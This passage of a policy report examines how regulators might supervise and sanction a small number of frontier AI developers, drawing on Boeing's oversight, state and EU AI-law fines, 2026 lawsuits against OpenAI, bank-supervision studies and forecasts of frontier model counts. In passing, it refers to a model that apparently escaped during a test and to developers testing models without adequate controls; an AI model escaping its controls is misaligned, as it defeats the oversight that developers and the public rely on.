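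About 77 percent of the agencies could inspect private premises without a warrant, and more than half could demand company records, even incriminating ones. Grabosky and Braithwaite concluded that most of the agencies were gentle by choice.

But it is hard to tell how much of the pattern simply reflects the number of firms available to prosecute. Suppose an agency with 10,000 companies obtains 30 convictions in three years, or three per 1,000 companies. At the same rate, nine small agencies with 25 companies each would expect about 0.7 convictions in total, with about an even chance of none. Grabosky and Braithwaite decided against using rates per company, partly because the number of companies was often uncertain and partly because they believed every agency faced more offences than it could ever prosecute. That belief is more plausible for an agency that checks shops' scales than for one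 that supervises a handful of banks.

The size of the companies may matter as much as their number. The sixteen agencies that mainly regulated large companies had a median of 0.2 convictions per 100 staff, compared with 33 for the other agencies. At all sixteen, the same inspectors also dealt frequently with the same companies. Grabosky and Braithwaite therefore could not separate two explanations for why Australia's central bank never prosecuted the trading banks. Its officials may have been able to persuade people they knew well, or they may have been reluctant to fight such powerful opponents. But the link between the number of companies and convictions per 100 staff remained after an adjustment for company size.

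A low number of convictions also doesn't show whether the companies obeyed the law. The agency saved the cost of a trial if a phone call got a mine to improve its ventilation, but it saved just as much if the mine ignored the call and the agency gave up. The miners were safer only in the first case. Grabosky and Braithwaite don't say which was more common.

One of their cases shows why a regulator might give up. Australia's Trade Practices Commission was the only agency with a clear policy of putting offences by big business first. It took the country's largest transport companies to court and lost. Its legal costs exceeded its annual budget, and it decided not to appeal.

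### Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates Boeing, which is rich, used to litigation and almost impossible to replace. Boeing and its European competitor Airbus make nearly all of the world's large airliners, so the FAA easily knows which company to watch, and it has dealt with Boeing for decades. Boeing should have been an easy case if having few firms and dealing with them repeatedly were enough for effective enforcement.

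In 2015 the FAA settled several investigations into Boeing's quality control and compliance with safety rules. Boeing paid $12 million and agreed to improve or pay up to $24 million more. Two crashes of its 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and many other authorities had already done so. In 2021 it collected $6.6 million from Boeing, most of it because the company had not met its obligations under the 2015 settlement.

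In January 2024, a panel blew out of a new Boeing 737 MAX in flight. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of safety violations around the time of that accident. Boeing's 2024 revenue was about $66.5 billion, or $3.1 million roughly every 25 minutes.

Criminal prosecution was also difficult. Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a charge that it had deceived the FAA about the 737 MAX. In 2024 the Justice Department decided Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty. A judge rejected the plea deal, the department negotiated a settlement without a conviction, and the judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

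The strongest measures limited what Boeing could do. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost the company more than $20 billion. After the 2024 accident, the FAA stopped Boeing from making more than 38 of the aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after its inspectors reviewed the production lines. The FAA could credibly threaten to keep the limit because the limit hurt Boeing without closing it. Withdrawing Boeing's permission to make aircraft would have harmed airlines, suppliers and about 170,000 employees, and both sides knew the FAA was very unlikely to do it.

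An AI regulator would also need sanctions between a small fine and a ban. It might stop a developer from using an unreleased model for research until the company had repaired its monitoring, or delay the next model by a month. For now, a frontier developer is easier to replace than Boeing, because customers could usually switch to a competing model during the delay. A developer would be harder to replace if a government had built the company's models into its defence or intelligence systems.

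### Fines under the AI laws

The maximum fines under the American state laws are tiny compared with developers' revenues. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The European Union can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

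| Law | Maximum fine | Share of revenue at $1 billion | Share of revenue at $20 billion | Share of revenue at $350 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.0003% |
| New York, RAISE Act | $3 million per repeat violation | 0.3% | 0.015% | 0.0009% |
| European Union, AI Act | 3% of revenue or €15 million | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The last column describes a company roughly the size of Alphabet, Google's parent, which had revenues of $350 billion in 2024, or about $1 million every 90 seconds. The maximum European fine for such a company would be $10.5 billion.

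The limits in the American laws are for a single violation, and a developer could commit many. If it failed to report 80 incidents and a court treated each as a violation, the maximum fine in California would be $80 million. That is still only 0.4 percent of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion. A law with a smaller maximum fine depends more on publicity, on customers who care about it, and on executives who want to avoid a long investigation.

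Frequent inspection can make up for a small fine only when the gain from a breach is less than the fine, as in the earlier calculation. If releasing a model a month early is worth $200 million to a developer, a $1 million fine would not deter it, even if it were sure to be caught and fined.

Large fines also have a disadvantage. A developer facing a $600 million penalty would have good reason to spend $50 million on lawyers, which is ten times the yearly cost of a small office that mostly reads filings. Some AI developers are already willing to sue. In December 2025, xAI challenged a different California law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data.

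### The first cases against AI developers

California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026, the largest American enforcement action so far, relies mainly on laws other than SB 53. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and endangered the public by testing models without adequate controls when it knew they were dangerous.

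SB 53 may still be relevant, because a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, and a similar allegation about the company's published safety framework could support a case under either law.

The older laws offer stronger remedies. According to Xinhua, California is asking for court orders to end the alleged practices, repayment of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and surrender of related profits. It is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. These penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted only 80 incidents, or $500 million if it counted 100,000 misleading communications. California courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson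 for misleading marketing of medical implants, based on roughly 240,000 violations at $1,250 each.

The case moved quickly at first. California served its subpoena on 30 September and sued 47 days later. The state did not have to search for a defendant, because there were so few developers and one of them was at the centre of a widely reported attack. The litigation still to come will be the expensive part. The complaint lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta, and OpenAI can afford many more.

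OpenAI's spokesperson argued that the lawsuit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This does not answer the accusation that OpenAI misled the public, but any regulator with a short list of firms will hear it often. California could reply more convincingly if it had asked the other developers for the same records and found that they had better controls or more complete disclosure.

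Private groups have taken a wider approach by suing several developers together. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Irreplaceable Education Fund brought in November with Public Citizen and two other organisations, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. One lawsuit can reach most of the leading American developers, which would be impossible in an industry with thousands of firms. It also brings five companies' legal teams into the same case.

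Florida had sued even earlier. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks. Like California's case, the lawsuit concerns deception and harm to the public rather than a duty found only in frontier AI laws.

The US Federal Trade Commission has also used a general law. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and Axios later reported that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. The commission is investigating under its Federal Trade Commission Act power over unfair or deceptive practices. It usually cannot use that power to fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order that binds the company for years and then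 seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. This gives the commission a form of escalating sanctions, though the first step may take a long investigation.

In Europe, the Commission sent its August information requests under the AI Act itself. Sending such requests to a few dozen companies costs little, and a provider that answers incorrectly risks the same 3 percent maximum fine as one that breaks its main duties. Defending a fine would cost the Commission much more, because the provider could challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice. In a case about the recent cyberattacks, the Commission would also have to show that the Act covers a model that escapes during a test.

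## Does close supervision make firms safer or supervisors lenient?

Fines and lawsuits mostly come after something has gone wrong, while close supervision is meant to prevent it. Close supervision costs far more than reading filings, but its supporters say the expense is justified because firms take fewer risks when officials follow them all year. Critics answer that officials who spend years with a firm start to share its views. Economists have tested the first argument in banking with some success. The evidence for the second comes mainly from inquiries into what supervisors did before banks failed.

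### What happens when supervisors pay more or less attention

Supervisors spend more time on banks that already look risky. At the Federal Reserve, poorly rated banks receive two to three times as many hours as highly rated ones. A simple comparison of closely and lightly supervised banks would therefore make close supervision seem to cause problems that were already there. To avoid this error, economists have looked for cases in which the amount of supervision differed for reasons unrelated to how risky the banks looked.

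*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) uses the Federal Reserve's district system to compare similar banks that received different amounts of supervision. Each bank belongs to one of twelve districts, whose borders date from 1913, and supervisors in each district concentrate on its largest banks. At the end of 2014, the largest bank in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion. A bank with $20 billion could therefore be a high priority in St Louis and a low one in New York. Supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 show that the top few banks in a district received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity, finances and ratings would predict.

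Hirtle and colleagues compared each top bank from 1991 to 2014 with two similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. At the top banks, the share of loans in serious arrears was about 25 percent lower, and earnings fluctuated about 40 percent less. The top banks were about as profitable as the others and grew at least as fast. The differences were largest in downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage. The economists estimate that 20 percent more supervision is associated with 9 to 10 percent less volatile earnings.

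The result for bad loans is statistically weaker than the one for earnings, and the top banks did not hold more capital. Being the leading bank in a region may also bring loyal customers and steadier profits, whatever supervisors do. The economists matched banks on their share of local deposits to reduce this problem, but accept that they cannot rule out this explanation.

More dramatic evidence comes from thrifts, or savings and loan associations, which mainly lent money for homes. In September 1983 the regional body that supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Texas and three nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Kandrac and Schlusche report in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018) that 37 of the 48 employees in its supervision division resigned rather than move. Two field agents remained to supervise almost 500 thrifts, and supervision did not return to normal for about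 two years.

The rules stayed the same, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare federally chartered thrifts in the district with those elsewhere that had kept their supervisors. By the end of 1985, the affected thrifts had raised the share of risky property investments in their assets by about 7 percentage points more than the others. They also grew 15 to 21 percent faster, and they used accounting devices to report more capital while their core capital fell behind. Similar commercial banks in the same district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such change, so the local economy probably doesn't explain the difference. Kandrac and Schlusche roughly estimate that the lapse in supervision caused 24 additional failures, which cost the government's insurance fund about $5.4 billion.

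Few regulators lose nearly all their supervisors at once, but the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency sometimes closes a small field office and moves its work to a larger one nearby. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2017), Gopalan, Kalda and Manela studied how banks behaved after these closures. They reconstructed three decades of office openings and closures from the agency's old telephone directories, as they explain in *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

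After a supervisory office closed, the ratio of capital to assets at the affected banks fell by 3.7 percent relative to other banks in the same metropolitan area, for example from 8 percent to about 7.7 percent. The ratio fell because the affected banks raised dividends by about 10 percent more than the other banks did, not because they lost money. This left them less capital to absorb future losses, and slightly more of them failed two to three years later. The effect was stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between the bank and its supervisors. Nearby state-chartered banks, which the agency does not supervise, did not change. Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, also found more risk-taking after closures, followed by larger loan losses and more failures in the crisis of 2008 and 2009.

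Banks became less safe when their local examiners' offices closed. If the examiners had mainly been protecting the banks, the closures should have made them safer. The benefit of having an examiner nearby therefore outweighed any leniency that came from familiarity.

But two details weaken the case for leaving the same officials with a firm for years. In early 1986 the other districts promised the Dallas office 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six weeks. The newcomers knew almost nothing about the local thrifts, yet risky investment stopped rising when they arrived. Gopalan and colleagues also found that banks with a longer relationship with the closed office reacted less to its closure. Close attention seems to matter more than familiarity with the firm, at least when the danger is as visible as a large stock of risky property loans.

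### What the bank studies can show about AI developers

Judging by these studies, AI developers would probably take more care if competent officials regularly checked their work. The studies offer much less guidance on how many officials each developer needs. The thrifts went from ordinary supervision to almost none, so their experience doesn't show what a regulator would gain by enlarging a team from ten people to twenty.

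Hirtle and colleagues also had to leave the very largest banks out of their comparison, because no bank of similar size ranked low enough in another district to serve as a match. The largest bank they could match had assets of just under $100 billion. A regulator of ten frontier developers would have the same trouble finding matches for most of them.

Measuring safety would be harder still. Before the Dallas move, regulators had already recognised commercial property loans as riskier than home loans, so Kandrac and Schlusche could count them. Researchers have no equivalent count for an AI model. Even for banks, Hirtle and colleagues could not measure safety by failures, because too few banks in their sample failed.

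Suppose close supervision cuts a developer's annual chance of a serious accident from 10 percent to 5 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual confidence level, a researcher would need about 430 firm-years of records from supervised developers and as many from unsupervised ones. With five developers in each group, the study would take about 86 years.

A regulator could learn faster from events it can cause itself. With ten developers to supervise, it might send teams to five chosen at random, wait a year before sending teams to the other five, and meanwhile simulate thefts of model weights at all ten. If the first five improved much more than the others at preventing these thefts, the regulator would have reasonable evidence that its teams had strengthened security. It would still know little about whether the teams had made the models safer to release.

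The banking evidence is relevant to AI because thrifts and AI developers have a similar incentive to take more risk than the public would choose, which gives an outside supervisor something to correct. The thrifts gambled partly with insured deposits, so taxpayers bore much of the loss when the gamble failed. A developer that releases a dangerous model likewise keeps the revenue while other people bear most of the harm.

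### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors can fail because they miss a danger, see it but do not act, or take the firm's side. Better access to records helps officials who are missing the danger, but not those who already have the evidence and hesitate to use it.

At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors first missed the danger and then acted too slowly. The bank grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to more than $211 billion in 2021, largely on deposits from technology companies. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and California's banking regulator closed the bank the next day. In the *Key Takeaways* from its review, published that spring, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was. They had rated its liquidity, meaning its ability to meet withdrawals, as strong every year from 2017 to 2021. But the bank relied heavily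 on deposits too large for government insurance to cover in full, and the owners of those deposits had every reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble.

In 2021 Silicon Valley Bank became large enough for closer supervision and was assigned a new dedicated team of supervisors. By December 2022 the team had 15 full-time members, as many as the Federal Reserve had assigned to some of the country's largest financial firms in 2014. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers had, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

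The Federal Reserve's detailed account describes the delays. In the autumn of 2021, the new team considered rating the bank's governance as deficient. The team and other Federal Reserve staff decided that they did not yet have enough support for this, because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only months earlier. The bank received the deficient rating in August 2022. Such a rating normally leads to a written agreement to correct the weaknesses, but several offices were still revising the draft when the bank failed almost seven months later. Examiners had also noticed weaknesses in the bank's handling of interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding until November 2022.

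Supervisors sometimes treated good intentions as progress. The bank had no chief risk officer from April 2022. Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve and FDIC reports* explains that supervisors decided not to cite the bank for a violation, because it was looking for a suitable person to fill the role.

Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticising them, though no written policy required this. In 2021 staff dropped a planned agreement about the bank's computer systems because they did not expect policymakers to pursue it. The number of Federal Reserve supervisors also fell by 3 percent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent.

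The reason for the delay is still disputed. The 2023 review led by Michael Barr partly blamed the loosening of bank rules in 2018 and 2019. Michelle Bowman, who later took charge of supervision at the Federal Reserve, ordered another inquiry from an outside firm, Starling, titled *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*. In its initial findings, Starling blames a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisors and the spreading of decisions across too many people, not deregulation, according to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*.

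Both inquiries have attracted suspicion. In a letter published in June, senators questioned Starling's ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 changes (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Starling's investigator replied that the work concerned "facts, not politics" (Campbell, *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, 2026). According to Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026), the initial findings mostly reassess three earlier government reviews.

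Both sides agree that officials hesitated, but supervisors were also hesitating before the deregulation. The Federal Reserve's inspector general looked at 35 banks that failed between 2009 and 2011 and noted that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted firmly enough in time. Deregulation may have made supervisors slower, but it cannot fully explain their hesitation.

An AI regulator could make the same mistake without any fondness for the developers.

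### How officials come to take the firm's side

Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the firms it oversees instead of the public. Material capture works through rewards, such as the hope of a well-paid job at the firm. Cultural capture works through social contact and admiration. An official who spends time every week with clever, successful people may adopt their view of what counts as a reasonable risk, without wanting anything from them.

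The clearest description of cultural capture comes from inside the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In 2009 its new president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had done so little before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed officials and concluded that many of them deferred to the banks and feared contradicting their own superiors. Strong findings became weaker as officials sought consensus in meetings. One official described seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

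Beim's evidence comes from interviews at one institution after a disaster, when people were looking for explanations, so it cannot show how much damage the deference did. The fear of superiors and the search for consensus also resemble what happened later at Silicon Valley Bank. When an official softens a finding, the record does not show whether the aim was to please a manager or the bank.

A later dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether supervisors have become lenient. The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs, and dismissed her after about seven months. Segarra alleged that managers had punished her for refusing to withdraw a finding about the bank's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding what had happened. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours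 of conversations, evidence that outsiders almost never have.

A short list of firms makes both kinds of capture more likely. An inspector who offends one chemical company can hope to work for hundreds of others, but a specialist who leaves an AI regulator will probably want to join one of the ten companies it supervises, which pay far more. Suppose an official earns $120,000 a year, could earn $1 million a year at a developer, and believes that a lenient report would raise the chance of a job offer by five percentage points. Three years in that job would bring an extra $2.64 million, so the lenient report is worth about $132,000 to the official, more than a year's salary.

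The evidence from banking is more reassuring than this arithmetic. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. If banks had mainly been rewarding leniency, fewer would have been likely to leave at those times. Banks seem to hire people who understand strict rules, which gives ambitious officials a reason to learn and apply them. This finding may apply less to AI regulators, however, because few bank examiners can multiply their pay by eight by taking a private job.

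Repeated contact builds trust, which makes officials and firms more open with each other but also makes it harder for officials to write a critical letter. Confidentiality makes any resulting leniency hard to detect. The New York Fed sent its largest firms about 1,500 confidential notices in four years, and hardly anyone outside could have known if half of them had been too mild.

Officials may also be lenient with a firm to protect the local economy. With Sumit Agarwal, the same three economists studied American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining under identical rules. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors. The economists found no sign that the hope of private jobs explained the difference, but state officials seemed to give more weight to local economic conditions. California could face the same risk, since OpenAI,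 Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

Pressure can also come from a regulator's own leaders. The Senate Banking Committee published another letter in which senators asked Bowman about reports that she had pressured or removed bank examiners after bank executives complained. The letter does not establish that the reports are true, but if they are, examiners at other banks would have learned to be careful even if no banker had won them over.

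### What each remedy costs

In January 2019 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the risk of capture among large-bank examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). It found that the OCC had policies to reduce the risk but also had weaknesses, including in how officials documented decisions and how the OCC managed conflicts of interest.

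An outside check on supervision depends on documentation. Suppose an examiner drafts a severe finding and a manager softens it after a call from the bank. If the file contains only the final version, an auditor cannot tell whether the manager corrected an error or did the bank a favour. Keeping each draft, with the reason for every change, takes some time, but it has smaller drawbacks than the other common remedies and doesn't reduce the regulator's knowledge of the firm.

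Rotation moves officials to another firm before they become too comfortable. Wills suggests doing this at least every five years. That limit would seldom have mattered at the New York Fed, where the senior officer for a firm stayed about 2.3 years on average. Each move discards much of the official's knowledge of the firm's people and systems. If it takes a year to learn how a developer works, an official who stays 2.3 years spends about 43 percent of the assignment learning, compared with 20 percent for one who stays five.

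A new team took over supervision of Silicon Valley Bank just as the bank was growing fastest, which is about the worst way to change supervisors. A team of ten that replaced two people a year would turn over completely in five years and always keep eight who knew the firm. The two who left each year could join the team supervising another developer, where their experience would help in comparing the firms.

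A cooling-off period stops officials from going straight to a firm they have supervised. American law already makes senior bank examiners wait a year. For an AI regulator, the drawback is that some specialists would never apply. A two-year ban on working for any of the ten developers would keep them out of most of the best jobs while their skills went out of date. A ban that covered only the supervised firm would deter fewer applicants, but officials would still have reason to impress the other nine. The regulator could soften a broad ban by continuing to pay people while they waited. Paying five departing officials $250,000 each for a year's wait would cost $1.25 million.

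Supervisors who work off-site have fewer of the lunches and friendly conversations through which cultural capture spreads, but they also hear less. Gopalan and colleagues warn that moving supervisors away from banks to prevent capture can do harm, and their own results are the best evidence for this. They found similar effects throughout their three decades of data, even as it became easier to read bank records remotely, so being able to read an AI developer's monitoring logs from anywhere may not make distance matter less. An official across town might read every alarm in those logs without hearing that the engineers had stopped taking alarms seriously.

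In a peer review, other supervisors check the team's judgments. The team keeps its knowledge of the firm, but decisions take longer and more people see the firm's secrets. The reviewers must also have had no part in the decisions they check. At the Federal Reserve, staff in Washington helped decide how to treat Silicon Valley Bank and also graded the San Francisco office that supervised it. They rated that office's supervision of large banks as strong for 2022, months before the bank failed. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure recognised the conflict between these two jobs. An AI regulator would do better to borrow reviewers from elsewhere, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

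None of these remedies does much to move officials who see a danger but hesitate to act. A law can push them by setting a threshold at which they must act. Since 1991, American law has required supervisors to restrict a bank whose capital falls below certain levels. This did not help at Silicon Valley Bank, because its reported capital looked adequate almost until it failed. A threshold works only if it measures the right thing, and nobody yet has a single measure of an AI developer's safety.

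An AI law could set a deadline for the regulator instead. If a developer had not corrected a serious weakness within 90 days, officials would have to restrict its use of the model concerned or record their reasons for waiting. They would have less freedom to be patient with a developer that was making real progress, but anyone who wanted to delay would have to justify it, whereas at Silicon Valley Bank that burden fell on the people who wanted to act.

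### Arbitrary pressure on a few named firms

Officials with wide discretion can also be too harsh, or harsh for the wrong reasons. A rule that covers 12,000 chemical sites is hard to use against one owner, but an official who supervises ten developers knows every chief executive and may know which of them recently criticised the government. When each developer has its own requirements, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a stricter demand reflects a greater risk or a grudge. The developer may not complain, because it will need the same official's goodwill later.

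A supervisor's informal request to pause an activity can work like a ban if it has no end date, and the supervisor doesn't have to justify it as one. In 2022 and 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits and supervises many smaller banks, asked about two dozen banks to pause or hold off on activities involving cryptocurrencies. The agency may have had good reasons for caution, since cryptocurrency firms were collapsing at the time, but its inspector general later criticised it for not telling the banks when it would finish its reviews. An AI supervisor could hold up releases in the same way by asking for one more test before each one.

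New York's Department of Financial Services, which will house the state's AI office, has faced a more serious accusation. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who then led the department, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with the group because it supports gun rights. It also alleged that she had offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated breaches if it cooperated. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held unanimously that the alleged conduct would violate the right to free speech, but it did not decide whether the allegations were true.

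AI developers may already be under pressure of this kind. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, states that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The claim appears in a summary that names no model, official or legal power, so it is only an allegation.

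The administration's AI Action Plan, published a year earlier in July 2025, had instead promised to remove regulatory barriers. It asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate advanced models for national-security risks in partnership with developers, but did not create a licence for releasing a model. The plan does not refute the claim, because policy may have changed since, and an official can discourage a release with a phone call. If the claim is accurate, a developer cannot know what it has to fix, and nobody can check whether officials are treating its rivals the same way.

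ARI would still let the government halt the development, internal use or release of a dangerous model in an emergency, under criteria Congress had written into law. Only senior officials in named positions could issue an order. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would have to find substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

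These limits would make it much harder to pursue a grudge, but they would also make the power useless for most of what supervisors find. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had 31 open findings and no proof that the bank was about to fail, and a supervisor who found weak monitoring at an AI developer would usually be in the same position. The regulator would need milder powers for such cases, such as ordering a correction by a fixed date. Each order would come with written reasons, which the developer could challenge before someone other than the official who wrote them.

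## Will the number of frontier developers stay small?

A regulator can write reasoned orders to ten developers but would struggle with a hundred. Forecasters expect well over a hundred models to pass the European compute threshold by the end of 2028. The number of companies will probably grow much more slowly, because one company can release several such models a year. A supervisor needs to know whether a forecaster counted models or companies before using the forecast to plan its staff.

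### Four counts that are easy to confuse

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, keeps a list of models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. By mid-2025 the list contained 33 models from only 12 companies. OpenAI had made eight of the models, Google six and Anthropic five.

Far fewer of these models were close to the largest training run, that of xAI's Grok-3, which used about 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Among the models with a numerical estimate, only six, including Grok-3, had used at least a tenth as much computing power. They came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Epoch AI gave no number for eight other models, all made by OpenAI or Google, so counting them would not add a company to this list.

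California's $500 million revenue test would shorten the list again, to about nine of the 12 companies. The nine include Huawei and the Saudi state oil company Aramco, which earn most of their money from other businesses. Aramco still would not count as a large frontier developer under California's law, because its model used about a tenth of the computing power that the law requires. Epoch AI estimates that only Anthropic and xAI had released a model above the law's threshold of 10^26 operations.

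| What is counted | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|
| Models at or above 10^25 operations | 33 |
| Models with at least a tenth of the largest run's computing power | 6 |
| Companies that made the 33 models | 12 |
| Those companies with more than $500 million in revenue | about 9 |

### Forecasts of model counts to 2028

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the first two of these counts. They assumed that the total computing power companies use for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40 percent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028, leaving the rest for research and for running models. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90 percent of training compute went to models that used at least a tenth as much compute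 as the largest.

The result depends heavily on how much of the total the largest run takes. At most two developers can train a model on that scale in a year if it takes half, and at most 20 if it takes a twentieth. Kumar and Manning drew values from this range and ran their model 1,000 times. The table shows their median results and, in brackets, the range that contained 90 percent of the results.

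| Year | Total models above 10^25 by year's end | Total models above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The total number of models above a fixed threshold can only rise, since a model stays in the count even after its developer withdraws it. The number added each year also grows, because the largest training runs keep getting bigger. Going by the medians, developers would release about 17 models above 10^26 operations in 2026 and 34 in 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would rise too, so the number of new models above it would stay at about 15 a year.

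Kumar and Manning checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and their ranges contained every actual count. Because they had fitted the method to data that included those years, this is weaker support than a check against new data would be. Their database leaves out many smaller models, so the real totals could be higher, but it also includes models that companies offer only in China, which European law does not cover.

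Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a similar forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, its cautious scenario has 10 models and its aggressive scenario has 80. The two forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The counts support the forecast for 10^25 better than the one for 10^26. Epoch AI had found 24 models above the lower threshold by the end of 2024 and 33 by mid-2025. At that pace, the count would have reached about 42 by the end of the year, close to the forecast of 45. Epoch AI thought another 22 models were probably below the threshold but could not rule them out. Above 10^26, it had found only two models by mid-2025, while the median forecast was seven by December.

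Neither forecast covers the number of companies, but the existing list allows a rough estimate. The 12 companies on it had made an average of 2.75 models each. At that ratio, 165 models above 10^25 operations would come from 60 companies. If each company had released twice as many by then, which seems more likely because the total is cumulative, there would be 30 companies. The same calculation for 10^26 gives between 15 and 29.

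24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, on a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25. He says that Anthropic wrote the bill and that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". The number of companies above that threshold will probably grow several times over, but 30 to 60 companies worldwide by 2028 would still be a tiny fraction of the technology firms in Silicon Valley alone.

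### What brings in new developers

Better training methods are the strongest force towards a larger number of developers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability, then compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models in the same generation shared a training method and data and differed mainly in size, so the comparison showed how much capability extra computing power adds.

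On this scale, multiplying computing power by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 units of capability. Better methods added about 0.297 units a year to the leading models. A year of better methods therefore raised capability as much as multiplying computing power by about six (e^(0.297/0.168)).

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today. At this rate, it would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach the capability today, 48 days in a year and eight days in two years. The number of operations required would fall below California's threshold almost immediately and below Europe's after about 15 months.

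The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Results from the three Llama generations ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold fall in the number of operations needed in a year. At the fiftyfold rate, the capability in the example would need only 2 × 10^24 operations after one year.

Computing power is also getting cheaper. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. Together with a sixfold gain from better methods, this would cut the cost of reaching the same capability by a factor of 7.8 a year. A capability that costs $100 million to reach today would cost about $13 million next year and $1.6 million the year after.

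Newcomers may not get the whole benefit, because the leaders keep many of their best methods secret and some methods work much better in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves about a tenth of the computing power in a tiny run but three quarters in a run of 10^25 operations. If most progress were of this kind, small developers would catch up more slowly than the sixfold average suggests.

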